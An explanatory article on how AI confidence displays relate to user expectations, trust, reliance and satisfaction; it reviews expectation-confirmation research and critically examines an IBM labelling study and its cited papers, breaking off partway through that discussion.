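# User expectations, AI confidence displays and satisfaction with intelligent systems

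## What are a confidence display, an expectation and satisfaction?

Many AI products show users how likely a result is to be right. A weather app gives a 70% chance of rain, and a chatbot begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Both are confidence displays, which show users how certain a system is, whether as a number, a bar, a category, a ranking or words. Expectations are users' beliefs, before or during use, about how well the system will perform. Satisfaction is their own evaluation of the experience afterwards. Designers often hear that they should use confidence displays to keep expectations realistic, because people who expect more than a system delivers end up less satisfied.

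Judging that advice means separating some quantities that everyday language runs together. "Accuracy" is the worst offender.

### Accuracy and confidence

Suppose the maker of an app that names plants from photographs advertises that it gets 85% of plants right. That figure is the stated accuracy, the share of correct outputs that users are told to expect overall. A user then photographs a leaf and the app answers "field maple, 60%". The 60% is a confidence score, the system's estimate of the probability that this one output is correct. If the user later checks twenty answers against a field guide and finds thirteen right, the observed accuracy is 65%. The three figures can differ without anyone misreporting them. For example, the maker may have tested the app on sharp, well-lit pictures, and this leaf may be a hard case.

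Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated stated from observed accuracy in large randomised experiments. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, then showed each subject the model's stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence. Their 1,224 subjects used a machine-learning model to help predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a date again. Subjects read that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of past cases. Each prediction came with a confidence score, between 0.5 and 0.8 for some subjects and between 0.8 and 1 for the rest. After twenty tasks, they learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. The same model was described as 60% accurate to one group and 90% accurate to another. Stated accuracy can vary like this in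 practice, because it depends on the data the model's maker chose for the test.

"Observed" is slightly too strong a word for that experiment, because subjects were told only the total and never learned which individual predictions were wrong. People using an email program notice many of its errors. In other uses they may never learn the right answer, and then the accuracy they observe is closer to an impression.

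In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, a few participants noticed that accuracy describes the whole model, while uncertainty applies to the current case. They thought accuracy did not need to be shown every time because users should know it before they start.

An accuracy figure also leaves out what kind of mistake to expect. A system makes a false positive when it detects something that is not there, and a false negative when it misses something that is. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlights requests for meetings. Highlighting "Yesterday's meeting was good" would be a false positive, and passing over "How about lunch? Maybe 1:30?" would be a false negative. They made two versions that were each right on 10 of 20 emails, so both were 50% accurate.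 But one made eight false positives and two false negatives, while the other made two false positives and eight false negatives.

### The forms a display takes

| Form | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Percentage | A weather app gives a 70% chance of rain |
| Bar or gauge | A plant app partly fills a coloured bar beside the name of a species |
| Category | A travel app marks a fare as having a "high chance" of falling |
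| Ranked options | A phone keyboard offers three next words, with the likeliest in the middle |
| Verbal uncertainty | A chatbot begins, "I'm not sure, but" |
| General disclaimer | A line under the chat box warns that AI can make mistakes |
| Declining to answer | A voice assistant asks the user to repeat a command instead of guessing |

Products and experiments mix these forms. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed a percentage with a colour-gradient bar and a pointer. Kocielnik and colleagues used a half-filled gauge to show the accuracy of the whole assistant. In a separate table of example sentences, they used labels such as "Very likely meeting request" for single results. Only the labels are confidence displays about a particular output. The gauge shows a stated accuracy, although the two kinds of display can look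 similar on a screen.

The general disclaimer fits awkwardly in the list because it stays the same whether the answer above it is solid or a wild guess. It works like a stated accuracy without the number. Apple's guidance for app designers describes a softer variant of declining to answer. When confidence is high, the Photos app shows pictures of a given person, and when it is lower, the app asks the user to confirm the face first. The same guidance advises setting a threshold below which an app makes no unprompted suggestion, so the user cannot tell that the software produced a weak guess.

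Some displays look like confidence scores but are hard to interpret as such. Apple gives the example of a music app that shows "97% match" beside a new song. It is unclear what would make that figure correct, and Apple objects that it does little to help people choose. An explanation such as "Because you listen to pop music" is more helpful.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of recorded chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026) distinguish verbal uncertainty cues (hedges or limits on certainty) from disclaimers (conditions or limitations on the response) and refusals. They treat hedging as a way of communicating, separate from calibration. A chatbot can say "I'm not sure, but" without having calculated a probability.

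### Calibration

A confidence score is useful to the extent that it matches how often the system is right. Calibration is that match. Of 100 outputs marked 80%, 80 should be correct, and of 100 marked 30%, 30 should be. Written as a formula, for every score p:

P(output is correct | score = p) = p

If only 60 of the outputs marked 80% turn out right, the system is overconfident at that level. If 95 do, it is underconfident.

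The mean confidence score of a calibrated system, taken over all its outputs, equals its expected accuracy. Engineers can therefore use mean confidence to monitor the accuracy of a model in use when they don't have the right answers to check against. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2024) proves that, under the calibration assumption, mean confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy.

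A system's average confidence score can match its accuracy even when its individual scores are misleading. Suppose a system marks half its outputs 90% and half 50%, and is right 70% of the time in each half. Its average score and its accuracy are both 70%, yet every score is misleading. This matters when reading experiments because Li and colleagues, like others, classify their AI by its average score. Their AI was right 70% of the time throughout, and they called it unconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident when its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80% respectively.

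An app's confidence scores can be well calibrated even if it is often wrong. Suppose the plant app handles 100 photographs. It gives 40 answers a confidence of 80% and gets 32 of them right, and it gives the other 60 a confidence of 30% and gets 18 right. Both scores match the app's actual accuracy, but it is still wrong on half the photographs. If users had expected it to name 75% of the plants correctly, it would fall 25 percentage points short, despite its calibrated scores. That expectation is realistic, since people in pretests for the email assistant expected about 75% accuracy. Kocielnik and colleagues set the assistant's actual accuracy at 50% so that most users would be disappointed. The gap between experienced and expected performance is called disconfirmation, and it is negative when the system does worse than expected.

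A display might still reduce users' disappointment by showing them early on that most answers have a confidence of only 30%. Whether it does depends on how users respond to it, which we can't tell from calibration alone.

### Where expectations come from

Nobody had told those email users to expect 75%. Kocielnik and colleagues draw on older research into attitudes and beliefs to name three sources of expectations: what people are told, what they infer from how a system works, and first-hand experience.

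People form expectations partly from what they are told, whether in advertisements, reviews, a friend's recommendation or a stated accuracy on a welcome screen. This information probably influences expectations most when people use a system only briefly. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who uses a system for a single session may not have time to learn how it behaves, and may rely on first impressions.

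To infer what to expect from a system, a user needs some idea of how it works. A user who knows that the email assistant looks for times, dates and words of invitation can guess that it will struggle with "Can we discuss in the morning?", which contains few of them. Most people don't have this kind of knowledge about the AI they use, so they rely on what *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) describes as folk theories, which are informal beliefs about what a system is and what it is for. These beliefs produce expectations even when they are badly wrong.

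First-hand experience corrects the other two, provided that people can tell when the system is wrong. Where they can't, expectations may barely reflect performance. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, gave each participant an AI advisor of low, medium or high quality without disclosing its accuracy. The median participant in every group expected the advisor to get three transcripts out of five right, which was about correct for the best advisor and too high for the other two advisors. People who expected more of their advisor were more likely to switch to its guess, but the researchers asked about expectations only at the end, so participants' earlier decisions to follow the advisor may have influenced their answers.

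Confidence displays are among the things people are told about a system, but they appear during use, one output at a time. They change people's beliefs. In the speed-dating experiment, some subjects used a model that was right on 55% of the first twenty tasks. Among these subjects, those who saw high confidence scores judged the model's predictions about 7 percentage points more likely to be correct than did those who saw low scores, even though the predictions were identical.

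### Satisfaction, acceptance, trust and reliance

Studies of AI products measure several things that readers could easily take for satisfaction. The table gives a typical measure of each.

| Concept | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The user's own evaluation of the experience after use | Agreement with "I am satisfied with how well the Scheduling Assistant worked" (Kocielnik and colleagues) |
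| Acceptance | Willingness to use, keep using or recommend a system | Agreement with "I would use the Scheduling Assistant if it was available" (Kocielnik and colleagues) |
| Trust | An attitude: the belief that the system can be depended on | Agreement with "I trust the AI's predictions" (Li and colleagues) |
| Reliance | A behaviour: following the system's output | Of the cases where a person first disagreed with the model, the share in which they switched to its answer (Rechkemmer and Yin) |

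Kocielnik and colleagues measured expectation before use by asking, "How well do you expect the Scheduling Assistant to work", on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

Labels vary between papers, so it helps to check what each paper measured. Rechkemmer and Yin group four measures under "trust": belief that the predictions are correct, a self-reported trust rating, how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and how often people switched to its answer. In the table's terms, the last two are reliance.

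The four do not always go together. An employee may dislike a scheduling tool but use it daily because the company provides no other. A person may trust a navigation app but ignore it on the way home out of habit. Similar gaps appear in experiments. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, trust ratings did not differ significantly between people whose AI showed low, accurate or inflated confidence scores, but these groups switched to the AI's answer at rates of roughly 40%, 57% and 70% respectively.

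Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, trusted human experts more than AI but relied on the experts less, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed its advice.

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows a system's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. To measure this, most studies have people answer on their own, show them the AI's advice, and then let them change their answer. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree. Reliance is appropriate in these cases when someone who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, or someone who was right keeps their answer despite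 wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of this kind and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

Agreement with an AI doesn't by itself show that people are using it well. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read explanations written by a language model agreed with 84% of the AI's correct predictions but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. People who saw predicted probabilities instead agreed with fewer of the correct predictions (76%) but recovered from more of the wrong ones (38%). Which group did better depends on whether it is worse to reject a correct prediction or to be misled by a wrong one.

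Satisfaction with an AI system can differ from how accurate people think it is and how much it helps them. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations raised satisfaction modestly but did not significantly change how accurate people thought the AI was. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found a sharper contrast when it compared styles of AI assistance for people judging information. The style that most improved their accuracy ranked only third in their stated preferences.

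## Why would unmet expectations make people less satisfied?

The usual explanation is that people judge a product partly against what they expected of it. On this view, falling short of expectations lowers users' opinion of the email assistant more than its low accuracy alone would. Marketing researchers developed this idea, called expectation-confirmation theory (or expectancy-disconfirmation theory), to explain how customers feel about their purchases. The early experiments behind it gave conflicting results on whether high expectations lower or raise ratings.

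### Pens and tape recorders

*An Experimental Study of Customer Effort, Expectation, and Satisfaction* (Cardozo, 1965) reported the first widely recognised test. The laboratory experiment varied how good a pen people expected and how much effort they made to get it. Among people who had made little effort, those with high expectations rated the pen lower than those with low expectations. This is a contrast effect, in which people exaggerate the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a disappointing pen seems worse than it is.

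The trend reversed among people who had made a lot of effort, so the experiment that introduced the contrast effect to consumer research also showed a condition under which it disappears. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019), a review of 325 studies, explains that Cardozo had predicted this exception. Having worked hard for a poor pen is uncomfortable, and people can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the pen isn't so bad.

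In *Consumer Expectations, Product Performance, and Perceived Product Quality*, Olshavsky and Miller (1972) varied both what people expected of a tape recorder and how well it performed. People who expected more of the recorder rated it higher. This is assimilation, in which ratings shift towards expectations.

A year later, Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, compared four theories by giving people different expectations of a ballpoint pen. They make different predictions about a product that misses or beats expectations:

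| Theory | Product falls short | Product does better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Expectation pulls the rating up | Expectation pulls the rating down |
| Contrast | Disappointment pushes the rating down | Pleasant surprise pushes the rating up |
| Generalised negativity | Being wrong is unpleasant, so the rating falls | The rating falls here too |
| Assimilation-contrast | A small gap raises the rating, a large one lowers it | A small gap lowers the rating, a large one raises it |

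Anderson found that people could evaluate a product less favourably when it fell far short of high expectations than when the gap was somewhat smaller. This result fits assimilation-contrast theory best, and it suggests that overselling a product slightly may help it, though overselling it a lot may hurt it. Two other experiments of the period, by Cohen and Goldberg and by Olson and Dover, were inconclusive.

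### Oliver's account

The marketing researcher Richard Oliver gave the theory the form that most later work uses in papers from 1977 and 1980. He borrowed from adaptation-level theory in psychology, which holds that people get used to a level of something and judge new experiences by how far they differ from it. A room feels warm to someone who has just come in from the snow. In Oliver's version, people compare the experience with what they expected. *Expectation confirmation theory*, a summary from Newcastle University, divides the process into four steps. People form an expectation, use the product, find the expectation confirmed or disconfirmed, and adjust their view. Satisfaction is the sum of the original expectation and the disconfirmation.

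Oliver also changed how researchers measured disconfirmation. Earlier experimenters had created disconfirmation by manipulating expectations or the product. Oliver instead recommended asking people afterwards whether the product was better or worse than they had expected. The method was convenient, and most studies after 1977 used it.

Oliver concluded that sellers should avoid promoting high expectations, because the resulting disappointment would lower satisfaction. But Schiebler points out that this contradicts Oliver's argument that disconfirmation measured in this way should be unrelated to prior expectations. If so, lowering expectations can't prevent disappointment.

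Schiebler pooled 47 samples and found that people who expected more reported slightly less disappointment. The correlation between expectations and disconfirmation was +0.12 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). If disconfirmation is performance compared with expectation, people who expect more should report more disappointment, and the correlation should be negative. People who say a product was "better than expected" may largely mean that it was good.

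Bhattacherjee applied the theory to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), a survey of people who banked online. In this model, users whose expectations are confirmed become more satisfied and find the system more useful, and both make them more willing to keep using it. The model leaves out what people expected before use and instead treats perceived usefulness, measured after use, as an updated expectation.

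Later researchers have reused Bhattacherjee's questions for many products. For example, in a 2019 study of shopping through mobile social networks, researchers asked people whether the experience was better than they had expected and whether most of their expectations "were confirmed". A happy customer will probably agree with both, whatever they expected. Designers can't learn from surveys like this what would have happened if the same customer had begun with lower expectations.

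### How high expectations can raise ratings

The oldest of several explanations for assimilation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people dislike holding beliefs that clash with their choices. Buyers disappointed by a phone they chose can feel better by rating it closer to what they had hoped for. Schiebler notes that this explains only half of the effect. A phone that turns out better than expected does not clash with the decision to buy it, so the theory does not explain why a low expectation would lower its rating.

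Deighton (1984) and Hoch and Ha (1986) proposed that consumers treat an expectation, whether high or low, as a hypothesis and look mostly for evidence that supports it. Someone who has heard that a plant-naming app is excellent remembers the orchid it got right and blames a blurry photograph for the fern it got wrong. Someone who has heard that it is useless does the reverse.

*When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* (Habel, Alavi and colleagues, 2016) compares expectations to a placebo, because they change how well the product seems to perform and not just the final rating. Higher expectations are harder to meet, which lowers satisfaction, but they also improve perceived performance, which raises it. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances.

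The best-known demonstration with a digital product is *Too Good to Be Bad* (2011), by Raita and Oulasvirta. In a usability test, 36 people tried a mobile device that was new to them. Some first read a positive review of it, some read a negative one, and a control group read nothing. Half of the participants then did easy tasks and half did hard ones. Afterward, those who had read the positive review rated the device significantly better than both other groups did, even after the hard tasks, most of which participants failed. According to the contrast account, people who read the positive review and then did the hard tasks should have been the most disappointed.

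The 36 participants were spread over six combinations of review and difficulty, with only about six people in each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also used the device for just one session, had not paid for it and did not depend on it. A good review may protect a product less well after a month of failures.

*An exploration of the relation between expectations and user experience* (Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk, 2015) found both effects in two online experiments. Participants read a slanted or neutral review of a simple game, played it and rated it. Their ratings moved towards their expectations when the game was consistent with them and away when it was not. This resembles Anderson's result with the pen four decades earlier, and it means the size of the gap between expectation and experience matters.

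### An equation for the two effects

The disagreement is easier to handle as a small equation. Let S be satisfaction, E expected performance and P actual performance. Then

S = a + b1·E + b2·(P − E)

Here a is a constant, b1 is the strength of assimilation and b2 is the strength of contrast. The term P − E is the disconfirmation. Collecting the terms that contain E gives

S = a + b2·P + (b1 − b2)·E

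If performance stays the same, raising the expectation by one point changes satisfaction by b1 − b2. Higher expectations lower satisfaction only if the contrast effect, b2, is larger than the assimilation effect, b1.

Suppose an assistant is right 50% of the time, so P = 50. One user expects it to be right 75% of the time and another expects 50%, figures close to those in the email assistant study. The coefficients below are invented.

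| | E = 75 | E = 50 | Effect of the higher expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 = 0.3, b2 = 0.5 | S = a + 22.5 − 12.5 = a + 10 | S = a + 15 + 0 = a + 15 | −5 |
| b1 = 0.6, b2 = 0.5 | S = a + 45 − 12.5 = a + 32.5 | S = a + 30 + 0 = a + 30 | +2.5 |

In both rows, the user who expects 75% gets 25 points less than that, and the shortfall lowers satisfaction by 12.5 points. But in the second row, the high expectation raises the rating by more than the disappointment lowers it. Evidence that disappointment reduces satisfaction is therefore not enough to justify lowering expectations. A designer also needs to know how much goodwill would be lost by lowering them.

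If b1 and b2 are equal, the expectation terms cancel and the equation becomes S = a + b2·P. Expectations then appear to make no difference, even though two processes are at work. Schiebler makes a similar point about Oliver's theory. If satisfaction is simply expectation plus disconfirmation, and disconfirmation is performance minus expectation, then expectation drops out and the theory predicts only that people are more satisfied when things perform better.

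The equation can't describe Anderson's result because it uses the same b1 and b2 for every gap. For a small gap to raise ratings and a large one to lower them, b2 would have to grow with the size of the gap.

### Why difference scores mislead

Researchers who measure expectations before use and performance afterwards often test whether the difference between the two predicts satisfaction. It usually does, with an average correlation of 0.48 in Schiebler's meta-analysis. This looks like good evidence that people judge products against their expectations.

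Unmet expectations may not make people less satisfied, even when the gap between performance and expectation predicts satisfaction. Suppose three people each expect an app to be right 60% of the time, and it turns out to be right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time for them. Suppose too that their satisfaction depends only on how often the app is right. Their difference scores (performance minus expectation) are −20, 0 and +20, and these predict satisfaction perfectly, but only because they rise with performance.

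The rearranged equation can mislead in the same way, because the coefficient of P is b2, which is also the coefficient of disconfirmation in the original equation. A researcher could therefore report a large b2 as evidence either for disconfirmation or that performance matters. Only the coefficient of E in the rearranged equation, b1 − b2, shows how raising expectations would affect satisfaction.

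Difference scores are also usually less reliable than the two measurements they come from, particularly when those measurements are correlated, and they hide curved relationships. If people dislike surprises in both directions, satisfaction falls at both ends of the scale, and a straight line fitted to the data may be flat.

Asking people directly whether the product beat their expectations doesn't solve the problem, because they still have to do the subtraction in their heads. They also have to remember what they expected, and using the product may have changed that memory. In Schiebler's data, answers to direct questions correlate with satisfaction more strongly than difference scores do (0.60 against 0.48), but the higher figure may be inflated because people answer the expectation and satisfaction questions at the same moment and in the same mood.

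Polynomial regression avoids the subtraction. It keeps expectation and performance separate and adds their squares and their product:

S = c0 + c1·E + c2·P + c3·E² + c4·E·P + c5·P²

Researchers can plot satisfaction as the height of a surface, with expectation along one axis and performance along the other. If only performance matters, the surface rises as performance improves and stays level as expectation changes. If any mismatch lowers satisfaction, the surface has a ridge where expectation equals performance and slopes down on both sides.

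An invented example shows how the extra terms make a ridge. Suppose S = 0.5·P − 0.01·(P − E)². Expanding the square gives c3 = −0.01, c4 = 0.02 and c5 = −0.01. With performance fixed at 50, someone who expected 50 has a satisfaction of 25, while someone who expected either 25 or 75 has a satisfaction of 18.75. A model based on the plain difference score can't represent this pattern. The two mistaken users have opposite difference scores, +25 and −25, so the model must predict either that one is more satisfied than the other or that the mismatch affects neither.

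Venkatesh and Goyal (2010), in *Expectation Disconfirmation and Technology Adoption*, used this method to follow 1,143 employees over six months as they began using new human resources software. Employees were less willing to keep using the software if it fell short of their expectations or exceeded them. This pattern is the generalised negativity in Anderson's list. Venkatesh and Goyal measured acceptance, as willingness to keep using the software, rather than satisfaction, so their result does not directly show that pleasant surprises make people less satisfied.

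Later studies with the same method did not all find the same pattern. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal found assimilation-contrast among 1,113 users of workplace software, and shortfalls mattered more than pleasant surprises. Of the five polynomial studies Schiebler lists, three found curved effects like these and two found that only performance mattered.

Polynomial regression can describe a mismatch effect, but it can't show that expectations caused it. Employees who expected a lot of the new software may also have been more confident with computers, or had more helpful managers. Researchers can adjust for these differences only if they measured them.

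### What would a convincing test look like?

To test whether high expectations lower satisfaction, researchers need to assign expectations at random and give everyone a product that performs equally well. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in skill, optimism or past experience. Because performance is also the same, any remaining difference in satisfaction comes from the expectations. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* comes close to this design by describing the same AI assistant to different people in different terms.

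The measured correlation between expectations and satisfaction depends on the study's design. Schiebler found a correlation of 0.29 across 82 samples. It was 0.40 in surveys that measured everything at one time, after use, 0.27 in surveys that measured expectations beforehand, and 0.18 in experiments. In an extreme case, a 2019 survey of people who used digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa, it was 0.83. People tend to expect good service from products that have served them well, and when asked after a good experience, they may remember their past expectations as higher than they were.

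All of these averages are positive, but the advice to lower expectations is based on the assumption that they are negative. The figure for experiments is a rough guide, because Schiebler also counted studies that manipulated only performance as experiments.

Statistical adjustment gives a similar result. Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck (2025), in *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction*, extended the meta-analysis to 184 samples. In a model reported in the web appendix, expectation had a small positive link with satisfaction (0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.18) when perceived performance and disconfirmation were held constant. Holding perceived performance constant is not the same as holding actual performance constant, however. If high expectations make a product seem to work better, as in the placebo account, adjusting for perceived performance removes part of the effect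 the researchers want to measure.

Individual experiments vary much more than the averages suggest. In the appendix's table of studies, two experiments by Ross and Kraft (1983), with 160 people each, show correlations of −0.16 and −0.22, so people who expected more were less satisfied. In a study of service failures by Choi and Mattila (2008), three samples of about 60 people each show correlations of 0.29 to 0.39, which means higher expectations went with higher satisfaction. In Schiebler's own experiment, which varied both the expected and the actual performance of a drugstore product for 269 people, the correlation was 0.02 and satisfaction depended only on performance.

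The effect of disconfirmation has also been hard to find in experiments outside marketing. According to *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model*, a conference paper about attempts to replicate the experiment, Van Ryzin (2013) tested the theory on citizens' satisfaction with public services and could not confirm it. In *I Expected More From You*, Penning de Vries and Knies (2023) ran two preregistered experiments on support from supervisors. Support that departed from people's expectations did not change their satisfaction, but perceiving a gap between support and expectations did affect it. A survey that asked only about perceived gaps would therefore have seemed to confirm the theory.

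Besides randomising participants and keeping performance equal, researchers have to check that their message changed what people expected, since people may not read a line of text on a welcome screen. They should measure satisfaction before asking about expectations, because a question such as "Was it better than you expected?" prompts a comparison that people might not otherwise make. They also need more than two levels of expectation, because an experiment that compares only a modest promise with an extravagant one could find no difference even if a promise in between would have satisfied users most.

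## Where does the claim about confidence displays come from?

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), an IBM paper about sorting customer messages, states the claim explicitly. It advises designers to think carefully about how they present a model's confidence and to set users' expectations accordingly because, according to three 2019 papers it cites, people are less satisfied when their expectations are high or do not match what the system can deliver.

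The advice works only if confidence displays change what people expect of a system, and if people are less satisfied when the system then falls short. Desmond and colleagues cite the three papers only to support the second point. Taken literally, their wording goes further than expectation-confirmation theory, because it implies that high expectations lower satisfaction even when the system meets them. They probably meant expectations that are too high.

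### The labelling experiment

Many machine-learning models learn from examples that people label by hand, which is slow and dull. Desmond and colleagues built an assistant that suggests labels, and tested it on short messages from customers of a phone company. Each message had one correct label out of 21. For example, "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" belongs under "Network Complaints".

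The participants were 54 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They practised on 21 messages with feedback and then labelled 79 more without it. They earned two cents for each correct label on top of a flat fee, so they had some reason to be careful.

One group worked without an assistant and chose from an alphabetical list of all 21 labels. The other two groups saw their assistant's five most likely labels in order, each with a percentage and a blue bar showing the assistant's confidence. A "View More" button opened the rest of the list. Both assistants used the same algorithm, which passes labels from labeled messages to similar unlabeled ones, but one had far more labeled messages.

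| | No assistant | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Known messages the assistant started from | – | 21 | 221 |
| Assistant's top suggestion was right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Correct label was among its top five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Workers' own labels were right | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Workers agreed with the top suggestion | – | 45% | 64% |
| Workers agreed with it when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |

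Workers with either assistant labelled more accurately than those without one, but the improvement was statistically significant only with the weaker assistant. With the stronger one, it narrowly missed the usual threshold. The difference between the two assisted groups, 79% against 78%, could easily be due to chance.

The confidence bars may not have contributed to the improvement. Workers with an assistant got the bars together with a suggestion, a shorter list and a ranking, and no group saw the suggestions without the bars. The experiment therefore can't show how the bars affected accuracy, let alone expectations.

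Desmond and colleagues varied the assistant itself and did not set out to test expectations. They didn't tell one group to expect a good assistant and another to expect a poor one, and they report no measure of what workers expected beforehand.

They don't report a satisfaction rating either. The closest measure is a questionnaire in which 91% of the assisted workers called the suggestions helpful and 80% called them accurate. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two assistants, even though one was right 15 percentage points more often. With fewer than 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. The workers also got no feedback during the main task, so they could only guess how often their assistant was right.

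Workers said they least liked the "View More" button and the long, badly organised list it opened. The assistant sorted that list by probability, so the labels changed position from one message to the next, and some workers wanted it in alphabetical order. Tasks in which they opened the full list took about 16 seconds on average, compared with 8 for the rest. Any dissatisfaction may have come from having to search for a label.

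### Why did workers reject more of the weaker assistant's mistakes?

The last row of the table shows the paper's most surprising result. Workers accepted 26% of the stronger assistant's wrong suggestions but only 11% of the weaker one's. Desmond and colleagues report no significance test for this gap, but the standard deviations they give (about 6 and 11 percentage points) suggest it is more than chance.

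Based on the figures in the table, workers agreed with about 88% of the weaker assistant's correct suggestions and about 90% of the stronger assistant's. So the gap doesn't mean that they ignored the weaker assistant in general. The difference was mainly in how much bad advice they accepted from each. Agreement doesn't necessarily show that workers accepted the advice, because they did not give their own answer before they saw the suggestion, and some would have chosen the same label anyway.

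Desmond and colleagues looked for an explanation in the confidence scores. They measured how certain each assistant was using entropy, which describes how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the assistant gives to label i. H is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all 21 labels are equally likely, so low entropy means high certainty. By this measure the weaker assistant was more certain than the stronger one, which spread its probabilities more evenly. The weaker assistant often gave high confidence to wrong labels as well as right ones.

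Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weaker assistant's confident mistakes may have made workers distrust it and check its suggestions more closely. The stronger assistant was right more often and had a more suitable range of confidence scores, so workers may have let its mistakes through. They present this as a conjecture ("It's possible that") and did not measure trust. The similar ratings for helpfulness and accuracy do not support the idea, but the groups were too small for those ratings to count heavily against it.

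Another explanation, unrelated to confidence, is that the two assistants made different mistakes. The weaker one got about 44 of the 79 messages wrong, and the stronger one about 32. The extra training probably removed many of the obvious mistakes and left those where the wrong label looks plausible. Suppose a customer asks what it costs to use a phone in Spain. A worker will reject "Return Device" at once, but might well accept "Activate Roaming" when the correct label is "Roaming Inquiry". An assistant whose mistakes are mostly plausible will mislead more people per mistake, whatever its confidence bars look like.

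The accuracy figures fit this account. They imply that workers correctly labelled about 72% of the messages that the weaker assistant got wrong, but only about 60% of those that the stronger assistant got wrong. The figures would also fit the distrust account, since people who trust an assistant too much will get more of its hard cases wrong. The results of the 19 workers who labelled the same 79 messages without an assistant could help to separate the two accounts. If these workers also did worse on the messages that the stronger assistant got wrong, those messages were harder. Desmond and colleagues don't report that comparison.

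Their conjecture also fits poorly with their advice. If it is right, the assistant with the more misleading confidence scores made people more careful, and they did at least as well with it as with the better assistant. This would be a reason to study confidence displays further, as Desmond and colleagues recommend, but it would not show whether anyone was less satisfied. The one worker they quote on the subject, who had used the stronger, more cautious assistant, complained that its suggestions were sometimes "clearly way off the mark" despite very high confidence.

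Experiments that vary the confidence scores but keep the suggestions the same can separate these explanations. This experiment changed the scores, the accuracy and the mistakes together.

### What did the cited papers measure?

The IBM experiment doesn't test the satisfaction claim, so the claim depends on its citations. Desmond and colleagues make a similar point earlier in the paper. They cite Bhattacherjee's survey of online banking customers, which did cover satisfaction, for a link between expectations and satisfaction. They then say, without citing a source, that showing a model's accuracy or confidence is one way to set expectations. The experiments they go on to describe measured how well people made decisions with such displays and, in one case, how much they trusted the model.

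The three papers behind the later, stronger statement come from the same 2019 human-computer interaction conference and are about explaining AI to the people who use it or are affected by it.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, ran the largest study of the three. They asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a master's programme. The algorithm added up weighted attributes of each applicant, such as test scores, and sorted them into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others browsed through fixed examples. Half of the participants in each of these two groups also saw a chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A control group got only a list of the attributes.

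Cheng and colleagues measured understanding with a twelve-question quiz. Compared with the control group, people who could change the details got two to three more questions right but spent five to seven minutes longer. None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust, and the differences from the control group were at most about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of half a point. Some participants said they were uncomfortable with an algorithm making such an important decision at all, including one who thought the algorithm was reliable.

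Nobody in this experiment could have been disappointed in the sense that the satisfaction claim requires, because Cheng and colleagues did not promise participants a certain level of accuracy and then deliver less. They chose a kind of decision whose quality is hard to observe, since nobody can easily check whether an applicant was suitable. They also did not ask how satisfied people were. The closest the paper comes is a remark in its abstract that poorly understood algorithms can "evoke negative emotions", which is part of the study's motivation and not one of its results.

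Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) say more about expectations in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, but their paper is mainly a conceptual framework. It links the ways people reason, and the mistakes they make, to kinds of explanation that might help. To try out the framework, the researchers built a tool that suggests diagnoses for intensive care patients. They met individually with 14 clinicians for about half an hour each. The clinicians thought aloud as they diagnosed one or two patients with the tool, and the researchers sorted their notes into themes.

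Expectations come up in two places in the framework. People look for an explanation when something unexpected happens, and they trust a system too much when they overestimate its accuracy. Wang and colleagues propose showing how certain the system is as one way to correct this excessive trust. This is close to IBM's advice and would have been a reasonable citation for the idea that designers should show confidence. But the proposal is about trust, and the sessions with clinicians did not test it.

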